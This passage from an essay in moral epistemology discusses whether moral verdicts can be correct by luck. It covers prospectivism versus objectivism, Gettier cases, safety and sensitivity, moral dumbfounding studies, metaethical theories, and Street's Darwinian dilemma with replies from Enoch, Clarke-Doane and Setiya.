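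Prospectivists say it was wrong to prescribe B, even though it worked. Zimmerman adapts Jackson's case to a doctor who is driving to a patient. One road will certainly take 30 minutes. Of two others, one will take 25 minutes and the other two hours, but she does not know which. She tosses a coin to choose between these two and happens to get the fast one. Her patient will be relieved that she came so quickly, but he could reasonably be very angry if he found out about the coin. Zimmerman thinks she wronged the patient by exposing him to the risk, and that her luck in the outcome did not make her act right.

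Clayton Littlejohn mentions in a review of Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* that Zimmerman was once inclined to agree with Moore and Thomson about the relevance of facts that the agent blamelessly does not know. In the book, Zimmerman argues that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes is wrong overall. A conscientious Jill would deliberately give A, even if she knew that it was not the best drug. He concludes that giving A cannot be wrong and that objectivism must therefore be false.

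Smith replies that the same argument would refute prospectivism. Harry, another doctor, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or try one of two treatments. A reliable colleague tells him that one of the treatments has the highest expected value, but not which one. With one treatment the patient might lose the use of her left hand, and with the other the use of her right. The worst that could happen without treatment is losing the use of a foot, which is much less bad. A conscientious Harry might well leave the tremor alone, although he knows that this is wrong by the prospectivist's standard. Smith concludes that Zimmerman's argument is defective, not that people should always avoid the worst possible outcome.

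Mason accepts that cases like Harry's can arise, but she defends prospectivism on other grounds. She argues that Jill should give A because she should not take a substantial risk of killing John. Mason takes this to be a moral requirement in its own right, not just advice on how to pursue the best outcome. An objectivist could answer that it is a requirement on conscientious people, not a condition of right action. But if John learned of the gamble, his complaint would be about what Jill did to him and not only about her character, which favours Mason's view.

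### The miners and the adviser

The philosopher Donald Regan's miners case has the same structure. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, and floodwater is on its way. The rescuers think each shaft is equally likely, and they have enough sandbags to block only one. If they block the shaft with the miners in it, all ten survive, but if they block the other, all ten die. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and only the lowest miner drowns. Blocking neither saves nine for certain, whereas blocking one at random saves five on average.

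So the rescuers should block neither shaft. But it seems that they ought to block A if the miners are in A, and B if the miners are in B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. An objectivist can accept this and say that sensible rescuers will knowingly do something slightly wrong. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane argue instead in *Ifs and Oughts* (2010) that the inference is invalid, although it looks like ordinary logic. A prospectivist can add that the rescuers ought to block A only if they learn that the miners are there.

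The case also shows the appeal of objectivism. Someone who knew where the miners were would tell the rescuers, "You ought to block A," and this seems true even before the rescuers have heard any evidence. Mason discusses a similar argument from Graham. A woman has promised to turn on a light at six o'clock. It is six, but all her evidence indicates that it isn't. A friend who knows the time tells her that she is obliged to turn on the light. Graham thinks that the friend is right, and that the obligation must therefore depend on the facts. Mason objects that this assumes what Graham needs to prove, and suggests that the friend is really reporting what his own evidence supports. If a knowledgeable colleague told Jill to prescribe B, Jill would ask how the colleague knew rather than call the claim false.

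On the prospectivist's view, advice can also change what someone ought to do. Suppose Jill's colleague has always been reliable, but this time he only tossed a coin before telling her that B is the cure. If she has good enough reason to trust him, and is now at least 99 per cent sure, she ought to give B. This was false when he began to speak, and his advice made it true, much as the neighbour who shouted at the calm owner made it true that the borrower should keep the weapon.

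### An onlooker can still be lucky

Prospectivists count fewer acts as right by accident than objectivists do, but they still count some. Zimmerman holds that rightness depends on what the agent's available evidence supports, even if the agent ignores or misjudges that evidence. If Jill has read about the three drugs but gives John drug A because she likes the colour of the box, she accidentally does what she ought to do.

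Verdicts about Jill's act can be correct by accident too. Suppose that John's brother, who knows nothing about the drugs or Jill's evidence, draws lots to decide which drug she ought to prescribe, and gets A. If prospectivism is true, his verdict is correct, because Jill's evidence supports A. On this view, an act's rightness depends on the evidence of the person acting, not the person judging it, so the brother's ignorance has no effect on what Jill ought to do.

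An onlooker who is well informed about the drugs can reach an incorrect verdict where the brother reaches a correct one. For example, a pharmacist might know that B is the cure, wrongly assume that Jill knows it too, and conclude that, given what she knows, she ought to prescribe B.

An onlooker can also be right about a motive by luck, like the soldier who called the sergeant's choice spiteful only to get out of the patrol. It would be harder to be right by luck if an act's rightness depended on what the agent believed she should do, but only when she was judging her own act. If Jill's belief that she should give A were enough to make giving it right, she could hardly be mistaken, so she would not need luck to be correct. Her patient's brother would still need luck, because he would be guessing what she believed.

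## The difference between being correct and knowing

In Plato's *Meno* (W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation), Socrates says that a man who knows the way to the town of Larissa can guide others there, and that a man who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take can do the same. Meno suggests that the man who knows will always find the way, while the man with the correct opinion will only sometimes find it. Socrates replies that the second man will find it too, as long as his opinion is correct. Meno then wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more than correct opinion.

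Socrates answers by comparing correct opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures could supposedly walk. The statues were fine possessions, but they ran away unless someone tied them down. Correct opinions, he says, do only good while they last, but they tend to run away too. They become knowledge, and stay, once a person ties them down with "causal reasoning" ("an account of the reason why" in the translation that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Text Analysis Presentation* uses).

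Knowing is more useful than merely being correct when something unexpected happens. If a stranger insists that Larissa lies the other way, a man who has only a correct opinion about the road may turn back. Similarly, a borrower may correctly think that he should keep a weapon from its mad owner but have no idea why. He may then give in when a passer-by reminds him that he promised to return it. If he knows that the owner might hurt someone, he can answer the passer-by. He will also notice when the owner recovers and this reason no longer applies.

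But a firm opinion is not always knowledge. The loan-denier, who thinks nobody ever needs to repay a loan, will keep the weapon whatever the passer-by says. So the important part of Socrates's answer is the reason why the opinion is correct, not how long it lasts. Even so, a person can have a good reason for a correct opinion and still be correct by luck.

### Justified, true and still lucky

Gettier showed this with two short examples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a slightly altered version of one, in which Smith is waiting for a job interview. She sees another candidate, Nelson, count ten coins and put them in her pocket, and she overhears the boss say that Nelson will get the job. Smith infers that the person who will get the job has ten coins in her pocket. But the boss misspoke. Smith will get the job, and by chance she also has ten coins in her pocket. Her belief is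 true and justified, but hardly anyone would say she knows it. Such cases are much older than Gettier, and *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases* mentions that the Indian philosopher Dharmottara devised some around the year 770, including one about a mirage that appears where there happens to be real water under a rock.

A moral case can be built in four steps:

1. A woman sees a man in the street threatening passers-by. He looks exactly like the weapon's owner, whom she has known for years, so she has good reason to believe that the owner has become dangerous.
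2. She concludes that the borrower should not return the weapon, which would follow if she were right about the man.
3. The man is in fact the owner's twin, whom she has never heard of.
4. The owner is at home, where a fever has made him violent that same morning.

Her verdict is correct and she is justified in believing it, but she doesn't know it, because she hasn't seen the danger in the owner's house that makes it correct.

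This woman was mistaken only about who the man was, but a person can also be lucky about a moral principle. David Faraci's *Groundwork for an Explanationist Account of Epistemic Coincidence* (2019) describes Leo, who believes that 89 is a prime number because a normally accurate textbook includes it in a list headed "Some Prime Numbers". The heading is a mistake, because the list is of Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it, and 89 happens to be both. Suppose a student finds a list headed "Promises that do not bind" in a respected handbook of ethics. The printer has put that heading above a list of promises that people often regret, which includes a promise to return a weapon to someone who has since become dangerous. The student concludes that a promise of this kind does not bind. She is right, and she had every reason to trust the book, but she was lucky. *Moral Worth in Gettier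 Cases* has a similar example, in which a thief with a rabbi's stolen phone happens to text the answer the rabbi would have given.

It is too strict to require that knowledge rest on no false belief, though this is an obvious remedy. If the woman had also received a letter from the owner's doctor about the fever, she would know that the borrower should keep the weapon, even though she was still wrong about the man in the street. Perhaps, then, her justification can include a false belief as long as it doesn't depend on one. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample to this too, from Brian Skyrms. Pete knows that matches of a certain brand have always lit, so he believes the one in his hand will light when he strikes it. This match is the first defective one, and friction cannot light it, but a freak burst of radiation does so just as he strikes. Pete was right by luck, even though all his evidence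 was true.

### Sensitivity and safety

Many philosophers have looked at what the person would have believed if things had been different. They have concentrated on two conditions, safety and sensitivity. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, and sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false.

A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it in the closest situation to the actual one where the belief would be false. It is safe if it is true in all the close situations where she forms it in the same way. The belief of the woman who saw the twin is not sensitive, because if the owner had not caught the fever, his twin would still have been shouting in the street and she would have reached the same verdict. It is not safe either, because the owner could easily have stayed well, and her verdict would then have been false.

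A belief can also be safe without being sensitive, as in an example from Jonathan Vogel that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Anyone can know beforehand that the 72 players at the Masters golf tournament will not all get a hole-in-one on a certain difficult hole in the first round. If they were all going to, people would still believe beforehand that they weren't, so the belief is not sensitive. But it is safe, because nothing like that could easily happen. The encyclopedia's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* names Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard as the foremost defenders of safety, though they spell the condition out differently. One difficulty is how strict the condition should be. If a belief only has to be true in the great majority of close situations to be safe, people can know before the draw that their lottery ticket will lose, which many philosophers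 deny.

### Principles that could not have been false

The verdict about the weapon could have been false, since the owner could have stayed sane. But it rests on a more basic principle, that the risk of an attack is a reason not to hand someone a weapon. Most philosophers think that basic moral principles, if true, are necessarily true, and so hold in every possible situation. If so, nobody who believes this principle could have been wrong about it, however they came to believe it, which makes their belief automatically safe. The belief also counts as sensitive on the standard theory of "if" sentences, on which any such sentence that supposes something impossible is true.

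This makes both tests useless for such principles. Hill, in *From Isolation to Skepticism*, imagines someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe in God. If God exists, he exists necessarily, so a person who gets heads and believes could not have been wrong, even though tossing a coin is an unreliable way to form a belief. The same is true of someone who tosses a coin to decide whether the risk of an attack is a reason to keep a weapon.

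The usual fix is to consider the method as well as the belief. Justin Clarke-Doane and Dan Baras point out in *Modal Security* (2020) that a belief can fail to be safe in two ways. Either the thing believed could easily have been false, which is impossible for a necessary truth, or the same method could easily have produced a false belief instead. The coin could easily have come up tails, and its owner would then have believed that the risk of an attack is no reason at all.

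Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, also counts false beliefs about similar questions against knowledge. On this view, the student with the handbook doesn't know that her principle is true. She would have read the same principle every time she opened the misprinted page, but she could just as easily have learned from it that she need not keep a promise to help her cousin move house, if that was also on the list.

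The repair depends on how one describes the method. Hill notes that one could describe anyone with a true belief as using the method of believing what is true, which never fails. He thinks the relevant method in his example is tossing a coin. That seems correct, but it is harder to say what the method is when someone has absorbed a moral belief over twenty years of growing up.

Sceptics use upbringing to argue that nobody knows that slavery is wrong. If you had grown up in a society that accepted slavery, they say, you would have accepted it too. Williamson replies that someone who had grown up among people convinced that the earth is flat would have believed that too, but this doesn't stop anyone from knowing that it is round. Only errors that could easily have happened count against knowledge, and a society of flat-earthers is too remote from ours. This is a good reply for someone whose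 country abandoned slavery generations ago. It is less convincing for a girl in a slave-owning town in 1850 who opposed slavery only because her parents did, if she had almost gone to live with an uncle who owned slaves. She was correct but could easily have been wrong. If she had thought about what slavery does to people, her belief would have depended less on where she lived.

### Believing something because it is true

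Faraci thinks that sensitivity and safety matter only as signs of an explanatory connection between a belief and the truth. Suppose two acquaintances run into each other in Minsk. If one is there on sabbatical and the other on holiday, their meeting is a coincidence. It is less of a coincidence, or none, if one followed the other or if both came for the same conference. Similarly, Faraci holds that a true belief is coincidentally true if its truth does not explain why the person holds it, the belief does not explain the truth, and no single thing explains both.

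Faraci argues that explanation can separate cases that safety cannot. In his example, Eula has good reason to trust a source that is supposed to list prime numbers. The source actually produces numbers at random, but they all happen to be prime. Faraci adds that in every possible situation the source would have given Eula the same numbers and she would have believed it. So she could not have been wrong, even by the repaired safety test, yet she is still right by coincidence. Bogardus and Perrin (2020), in *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True*, object that a source that could only ever produce primes is not random. This is a fair objection to the example, though they agree with Faraci that explanation is what counts.

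Bogardus and Perrin give their own example, in which Smith looks at a very accurate clock at 8:22 and correctly believes that it is 8:22. Someone has left a radioactive substance nearby that could at any moment have frozen the clock at 8:22, but it hasn't done so yet. Smith could easily have looked a minute earlier or later and read the wrong time from a frozen clock, so her belief is not safe. But the clock is working when she looks, and Bogardus and Perrin think it obvious that she knows the time.

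A moral judge can be in Smith's position. Suppose someone had put a drug in the weigher's wine that would have made everybody look dangerous to him, but he happened not to drink it. He could easily have been unfit to judge, but he based his judgement on the real danger, and it seems harsh to deny that he knew.

Another example, from Alvin Goldman, is a problem for this view. A driver sees a real barn in a district full of fake ones that look just like it. The barn explains why she believes she is looking at a barn, but many philosophers deny that she knows it. Similarly, the weigher might live in a town full of actors pretending to be mad, and happen to be watching the one man who really is. If he doesn't know that the man is dangerous, a connection with the truth is not always enough for knowledge. Faraci claims only that his condition is sufficient for coincidence, so it can be correct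 even if some lucky beliefs don't meet it.

Many philosophers think that moral facts have no effects, so it may also seem odd that a moral truth could explain anything. In the weigher's case, the owner's madness seems to explain both the moral truth and the weigher's belief. The madness makes it true that the borrower should keep the weapon, and it also led the weigher to think so. A sceptic can reply that madness makes this true only given a moral principle, and that it would be a much larger coincidence if people's principles happened to be correct.

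### The five judges again

For simplicity, suppose that all five judges of the borrowed weapon believe their verdict, that greed motivated the coveter, and that the copier's neighbour is careful. Suppose also that the owner went mad only recently, so he could easily have been sane.

| Judge | Sensitive? | Safe? | Does the danger explain the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tosser | No | No | No |
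| Copier | Yes | Yes, unless he could easily have copied someone careless | Yes, through the neighbour |
| Coveter | No | No | No |
| Loan-denier | No | No | No |
| Weigher | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Because his neighbour is careful, the person who copied the neighbour's answer may well know that the borrower should keep the weapon, but he doesn't understand why in the way that the person who weighed the reasons does.

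The tests disagree if the owner has been violent for many years and is very unlikely to change. The verdict that the borrower should keep the weapon could then hardly have been false. The coin-tosser could still easily have said the opposite, but the coveter and the loan-denier would always reach this verdict, so their beliefs become safe in the simple sense, even though they are no closer to knowing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar example from Avram Hiller and Ram Neta. Smith has strong but misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Unknown to Smith, Brown has no musical talent. Smith's belief could not easily have been false, but she is correct by luck.

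One can again repair the safety test by looking at similar questions. The loan-denier would also wrongly tell someone to keep a borrowed cloak from a sane owner who was cold. But it is simpler to say that the danger played no part in his thinking, so in this case, at least, the explanatory test comes closer to what is wrong with his belief.

Some luck doesn't prevent knowledge. Suppose the weigher knows about the danger only because he happened to look out of the window as the owner attacked the baker. The encyclopedia's example is a bank teller who looks up just as a robber's mask slips, and recognises the president of the bank. She was lucky to see his face, but she knows who robbed her. Mylan Engel calls this evidential luck, and contrasts it with veritic luck, which is luck in being correct given the evidence one has. Engel and Pritchard agree that only veritic luck prevents knowledge,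 though Pritchard defines it by what the person would have believed in similar situations. The woman who saw the twin had veritic luck. Hamid Vahid thinks that evidential luck also prevents knowledge when a person could easily have lacked any justification for her belief. But this would imply that the teller doesn't know who the robber was.

Many people owe their moral opinions to a harmless kind of luck. A man might change his mind about prisons because he happened to share a train carriage with a former prisoner, who told him what solitary confinement was like. He was lucky to meet her, but if what she told him is true and relevant, he is not correct by accident.

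### Bad reasons for good decisions

A judge can give a bad reason for a correct verdict without being merely lucky. John Stuart Mill discusses an example in *A System of Logic*. A man of practical good sense had become governor of a colony and would have to preside in court without legal training. Lord Mansfield, the eighteenth-century English judge, advised him to give his decisions boldly, because they would probably be right, but never to give his reasons, because they would almost certainly be wrong.

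Mill thought it absurd to suppose that the governor's bad reasons would be the source of his good decisions. The governor would think of those reasons only afterwards. Impressions from past experience, which he had never turned into general principles, would really guide him. His stated reasons might be worthless even though the reasons he acted on were good. His decisions would then be no more accidental than those of a cook who seasons a soup well but has a mistaken theory about salt.

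Williamson gives some support to this view. People can recognise that someone is being rude or cruel without reasoning step by step, much as they recognise a type of plant or furniture. He also points out that people are often more sure that a particular poisoning was wrong than of any general principle they might have deduced it from. So even if a person's principle turns out to have exceptions, her verdict may not have been a guess.

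Psychologists have tried to find people in the governor's position. For *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000), Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed about thirty students individually. In one story, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and come to no harm. Only about 20 per cent of the students said this was all right. The interviewer argued against whatever reasons the others gave, for example by reminding them of the contraception if they mentioned pregnancy. Many dropped one reason after another but kept their verdict, and some said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

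Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) doubted that these people had run out of reasons. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, they report three studies in which many participants did not believe that the siblings would be unharmed. When the researchers took account of this, and of people who thought that incest was wrong whatever its effects, the proportion who were dumbfounded fell to about zero. Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2020) replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* that people may agree with a reason a researcher offers even if it had nothing to do with their verdict. They proposed checking whether people could state the reason themselves and whether they applied it to other cases.

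Even if moral dumbfounding is common, it supports only half of Mill's explanation. It would show that people's stated reasons are often not the ones that moved them, but disgust might have moved them instead, and disgust is not obviously a good guide to right and wrong. The story of Julie and Mark also can't show whether people's verdicts are reliable, because philosophers disagree about which verdict is correct. Mansfield trusted the governor for his good sense and experience. To find out whether this trust was justified, one would have to give the governor many cases with uncontroversial answers, including pairs that differed in only one important respect, and see whether his decisions changed when they should.

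## What theories of moral truth say about accidental correctness

A moral judgement can be correct by accident only if it could have been incorrect. Whether it could depends partly on what makes moral judgements correct, and philosophers have very different theories about that. The table applies the main theories to the judgement about the borrowed weapon, "Returning it would be wrong".

| Theory | When the verdict is correct |
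|---|---|
| Realism | When returning the weapon is wrong, independently of what anyone thinks or would think about it |
| Simple subjectivism | When the speaker disapproves of returning it |
| Cultural relativism | When the moral code of the speaker's culture forbids returning it |
| Ideal-observer theory | When a fully informed and impartial observer would disapprove of returning it |
| Constructivism | When the verdict would survive if the people concerned made all their values and judgements coherent |
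| Expressivism | The verdict expresses an attitude, and to call it correct is to share that attitude |
| Error theory | Never, because no act has the property of being wrong |

### How much room each theory leaves for luck

Realism leaves the most room for accidental correctness. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street explains in what sense realists think moral truth is independent of our attitudes. Hitler was morally depraved partly because of what he valued, so this truth depends in one way on his attitudes. But realists think it does not depend on what he or anyone else thinks of those values, even after reflection. So if the coin-tosser is correct, he is correct by chance.

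According to simple subjectivism, a moral verdict reports the speaker's own attitude and is true if he has that attitude. A sincere speaker does have it, so his sincerity makes his verdict correct. If the coveter's greed has led him to disapprove of returning the weapon, his verdict is as correct as the weigher's, and not by luck. If the coin-tosser says the same words without disapproving of anything, he is incorrect, however dangerous the owner may be. A speaker can be correct by luck only when he doesn't know his own attitude. For example, a man who can't tell whether he disapproves of returning the weapon or is merely frightened might guess correctly.

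Cultural relativism allows slightly more accidental correctness, because a traveller can make a lucky guess about the local code. But a reformer who says that her own culture's code is unjust is mistaken by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two people from different cultures who disagree about whether women must veil their faces in public. A relativist can say that each knows what is acceptable in his or her own culture. G. E. Moore objected that they would then not disagree, because they would be talking about different things. The problem is worse for simple subjectivism, under which even two neighbours could not disagree about the weapon. Subjectivism also undermines the argument that the coin-tosser must be correct if the weigher is, since each would be talking about himself.

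Ideal-observer theories appeal to the attitudes of an idealised judge. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, the observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and has no personal stake or passion that could bias him. None of the five judges is like this, so any of them could be wrong, and the coin-tosser is correct by accident if the toss matches the observer's attitude. Only the observer could not be correct by accident, because he could not be mistaken.

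Constructivism also allows for mistakes. On one view that Street gives as an example, a person has a reason to do something if she would judge that she has it after bringing her judgements into harmony with one another, a state called reflective equilibrium. She may have the reason now without realising it. Suppose the loan-denier would give up his principle on reflection but still want to keep the weapon from a madman. His present verdict is then correct by accident. But if his principle would survive reflection, it is true for him on this view, and his verdict is not accidentally correct.

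Expressivists can call a moral judgement correct even though, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they hold that moral language does not describe the world. The early emotivists thought that it expresses feelings of approval or disapproval, while Allan Gibbard later argued that it expresses a person's acceptance of norms. An expressivist can still hold that to call a verdict true is simply to repeat it. The weigher can then call the coin-tosser's verdict true and mean only that returning the weapon would be wrong.

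Expressivists find it harder to explain how a person can think that she herself might be mistaken. Simon Blackburn suggests that she is worrying that she would change her mind if she had, for example, more information, sympathy or imagination. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that some of her attitudes might survive every such improvement. On Blackburn's account, she could not then regard those attitudes as possibly mistaken, though she could think this of other people's equally stable attitudes. Blackburn answered that he was explaining what people do when they worry about error, not defining "mistaken".

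Gibbard's *Thinking How to Live* (2003) treats judgements about what one ought to do as plans for what to do in that situation. To think someone mistaken is to reject their plan, and to credit them with knowledge is, roughly, to plan to rely on their judgement. Expressivists can therefore say that when the weigher calls the coin-tosser merely lucky, the weigher is agreeing with him about the weapon but would not rely on him next time.

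Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie agree with realists that moral verdicts are attempts to describe moral facts, but they think there are no such facts. On this view, all five judges are incorrect, and none could have been correct by luck. But someone who denies a moral verdict could be. If nothing is morally wrong, anyone who denies that returning the weapon would be wrong is correct, at least if the denial does not also imply that returning it is morally permitted. A passer-by who denies it only because he thinks the owner is sane would be correct by accident.

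### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Even the weigher relied on the moral principle that a danger to other people is a reason not to do something. If realism is true and he was lucky to have this principle, his whole moral outlook might be correct only by accident.

Street argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that saw an act's danger to its life as a reason to do it would throw itself off cliffs. People in many cultures think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return kindness. Hardly anyone thinks a person's kindness is a reason to harm him. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to help others who have groomed them or shared food with them.

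Street thinks that selection influenced people's moral judgements indirectly, by shaping more basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt called on to kill offspring that were not their own, and females might not have held it against them. She admits that such evolutionary explanations are speculative, and argues only for what follows if they are roughly correct.

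Street's dilemma concerns how natural selection relates to the independent moral truths that realists believe in. If there is no relation, letting selection shape one's values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by chance. A realist could reply that people have used reason to correct their values. Street answers that people can test a moral judgement only against other moral judgements, so reflection will not help if most of those are mistaken. This seems right about reflection that only makes judgements more consistent, since a consistent outlook can still be false.

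Another possibility is that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with the hypothesis that moral judgements were useful because they linked circumstances to helpful responses, much as a reflex makes a person pull their hand away from a hot surface. For example, the judgement that one should repay help led people to cooperate, and would have done so whether it was true or false. Street thinks the second hypothesis is clearer, assumes less, and better explains why people make these moral judgements rather than others.

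Street concludes that people should reject realism rather than morality. If moral truth depends on people's attitudes, as constructivists think, then whatever shaped those attitudes unsurprisingly also led people towards the truth. Clarke-Doane objects in *Debunking Arguments* that people don't normally respond this way when they discover a bad source. If we learn that a man who described a new species of bird is a pathological liar, we stop believing what he said about the bird, but we don't conclude that facts about birds depend on our beliefs. Street can still reach her conclusion if wholesale moral scepticism is less credible than giving up realism, but a committed realist may not accept that further claim.

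### The coincidence argument

*What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* (Clarke-Doane 2016) describes a similar, earlier problem in the philosophy of mathematics. Paul Benacerraf asked how anyone could know about numbers, which do not cause anything. He relied on a causal theory of knowledge that most philosophers have since abandoned, but Hartry Field's version of the problem does not need that theory. Field grants that mathematical beliefs are true and that people have some reason to hold them, but asks what explains the match between the beliefs and the facts. He thinks that if this seems impossible in principle to explain, that counts against the beliefs.

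The moral version goes as follows:

1. Moral truths do not depend on what people believe.
2. Moral truths did not help to cause people's moral beliefs.
3. If neither explains the other, and nothing explains both, any general match between them is a coincidence.
4. If someone's beliefs could be true only by a huge coincidence, that is a reason to give them up.

Hill compares moral beliefs with detailed beliefs about the inhabitants of a planet so distant that nothing there has ever affected us. Even if those beliefs happened to be true, nobody should trust them.

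Williamson rejects the second premise. He suggests that an act's wrongness may be a better candidate than its exact physical details for the cause of someone's belief that it is wrong, because those details could have been slightly different without changing the belief. This may well explain how a witness comes to judge that a particular poisoning was wrong, but not why she was right to think that poisonings of that kind are wrong in the first place.

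Field wants only a modest explanation, like the one scientists can give for why eyesight is fairly reliable. They describe how eyes evolved and how they work. This would not satisfy someone who thinks life is a dream, because scientists had to use their eyes to find the explanation, but the argument is not meant to rest on the general worry that all our beliefs might be false.

If the argument works against ethics, it may also work against arithmetic. The philosopher Richard Joyce thinks it would be absurd for such an argument to cast doubt on 1 + 1 = 2, but he denies that his own does. Ancestors who could add seem to have had an advantage because their sums were true. If there was one lion to the left of a bush and another to the right, someone who thought that 1 + 1 = 0 might walk out and get eaten. Clarke-Doane replies that the danger comes from the lions, and that we can state in logic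 how many there are without referring to numbers. In *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024), he concludes that anyone who rejects moral realism because of doubts about how we could know moral truths should reject mathematical realism too. This makes the coincidence argument harder to accept, though it does not show which premise is false.

### Enoch's third factor

David Enoch, in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), tries to explain the match between people's moral beliefs and moral truths without saying that either caused the other. He looks for a third factor that explains both. Selection pushed people towards beliefs that helped them survive, such as that they should feed their children and avoid needless fights. If survival is usually good, many of these beliefs will be true, because they recommend actions that promote survival. So selection could have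 led people towards moral truths even though those truths had no effect on it.

The obvious objection is that Enoch's explanation of why people are good at finding moral truths already assumes one, that survival is good. *Moral Lottery* (2011), a philosophy blog post, quotes Street's comparison of the realist to someone who insists, without independent evidence, that they won the New York Lottery. People might have had countless coherent outlooks, and the realist claims that ours is one of the true ones.

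Street also imagines humans who had evolved more like social insects and cared about their own survival only as far as it helped the community. Their philosophers could defend this outlook just as Enoch defends ours, by saying that the good of the community is what matters, that selection led them to value it, and that their moral judgements are therefore reliable.

In Enoch's defence, explaining why eyesight is reliable also relies on eyesight. And a third-factor explanation doesn't imply that all our moral beliefs are correct. Someone who thinks that all survival is good may notice that selection favoured loyalty to one's own group, and come to distrust a feeling that outsiders matter less. Enoch also allows that it may still be a small coincidence that selection pushed people towards something good. So the third factor makes our moral reliability less mysterious if we are roughly right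 about what matters, but it gives little help to someone who doubts that we are.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that a realist can respond to Street whether or not a moral claim is true, such as the claim that pain is usually bad. If it is true, selection has led people to at least one important truth. If it is false, people are badly mistaken, and a realist should accept the sceptical conclusion that Street finds far-fetched. Skarsaune concludes that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge. But a realist can't tell from this argument whether the claim is true.

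### Beliefs that could not easily have been different

Clarke-Doane argues that basic moral beliefs may be safe, meaning that they could not easily have been false. Suppose that a moral principle is necessarily true and that evolution made it almost inevitable that people would believe it. The principle is then true with probability 1 and believed with probability close to 1, so the probability that people correctly believe it is also close to 1.

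Ironically, evidence of the kind Street gives could therefore make moral beliefs more secure. The more firmly selection fixed people's basic values, the less easily they could have had different ones. Clarke-Doane claims only that Street's evolutionary story is compatible with those values being inevitable, not that selection did make them so. The example of the lions refutes him only if humans could easily have evolved like lions.

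He connects this with a principle he calls Modal Security. Under this principle, information can undermine all of someone's beliefs of a certain kind only by giving reason to doubt that those beliefs are both sensitive and safe. If Street's evolutionary story gives no such reason, it does not undermine moral beliefs. In *Modal Security*, Clarke-Doane and Baras defend the principle against several possible counterexamples.

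One test case involves a machine that sorts sentences into logically valid and invalid ones. It has always been correct so far, and someone with no other beliefs about validity accepts its last five answers, all "valid". She then learns that the machine was stuck on "valid" for those five. The machine could not have given another answer, and the sentences, if valid, could not have been invalid, so her beliefs seem safe. But she should clearly stop trusting them.

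Clarke-Doane replies that her beliefs were not really safe, because the machine could easily have received an invalid sentence and called it valid. He admits that this reply depends on which beliefs count as the same kind. The reply may also weaken his defence of moral beliefs. If selection gave people a true belief that they should care for their children, it may also have given them a false one that strangers hardly matter. In that case selection, like the stuck machine, easily produces mistakes about similar questions.

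Hill thinks that safety can be too easy to achieve. He imagines people who believe in ghosts that have no effect on anything and that nobody could ever detect. A ghost appears and follows anyone who is over five feet tall. If this were a deep enough law about reality, believers who applied it correctly would always be right, and their beliefs would be safe. But they would have no good reason to believe in the ghosts.

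Hill also argues that moral beliefs are insensitive if one takes impossible situations seriously. If torturing babies for fun had not been wrong, people would still have believed that it was, since wrongness has no causal powers on the view he is considering. Clarke-Doane replies that the same reasoning would threaten ordinary beliefs about furniture. If atoms arranged in the shape of a chair had failed to make up a chair, people would still have believed that they were sitting on one. This is a good defence against the charge of insensitivity, but it does not explain why people's moral beliefs match the truth. Topey (2020) says in *Realism, reliability, and epistemic possibility* that philosophers disagree about what would count as a satisfactory explanation.

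### Setiya's tie to human nature

In *Knowing Right from Wrong* (2012), Kieran Setiya argues that a reliable method is not enough for knowledge if the person could only have come to use it by accident. She must use it because it is reliable. He thinks that if moral facts were wholly separate from people's beliefs, only something like God could ensure this. He concludes that moral knowledge requires a constitutive tie between moral facts and human beliefs, meaning that their connection is part of what makes one or the other what it is.

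A theory can easily tie moral belief too closely to moral truth. If people had the concept of virtue only when most of their beliefs about virtue were true, a community that praised cruelty could hardly be mistaken about virtue, because it would not be thinking about virtue at all. Setiya himself raises this objection against simple forms of constructivism and some forms of realism. Whole communities have defended slavery, so a theory that makes moral knowledge possible by ruling out moral error goes too far.

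He answers that moral facts are tied to human nature, not to the beliefs of each person or community. He thinks humans are naturally disposed to believe moral truths when they know the relevant non-moral facts. This is a claim like "cats have four legs", which is true even though some cats have lost one. People who grow up in bad conditions may not develop this disposition, so individuals and even whole communities can be wrong. When someone judges well because of this disposition, their judgement is not correct by accident.

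This explains how error is possible, but Setiya still needs evidence that human nature is disposed towards moral truth, and not just loyalty to family and suspicion of strangers. He admits that the evidence is meagre and speaks of hope and faith. He also told Richard Marshall, in *What Anscombe Intended & Other Puzzles*, that standards of justification in ethics are "biased towards the truth". A person who reasons well about morality is justified, and an egoist who reasons badly is not, even if neither can convince the other. Setiya accepts that he can show the egoist to be wrong only by appealing to standards the egoist rejects. If he is right about human nature, many people have moral knowledge but may not be able to prove it to anyone who doubts them.

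### The price of independence

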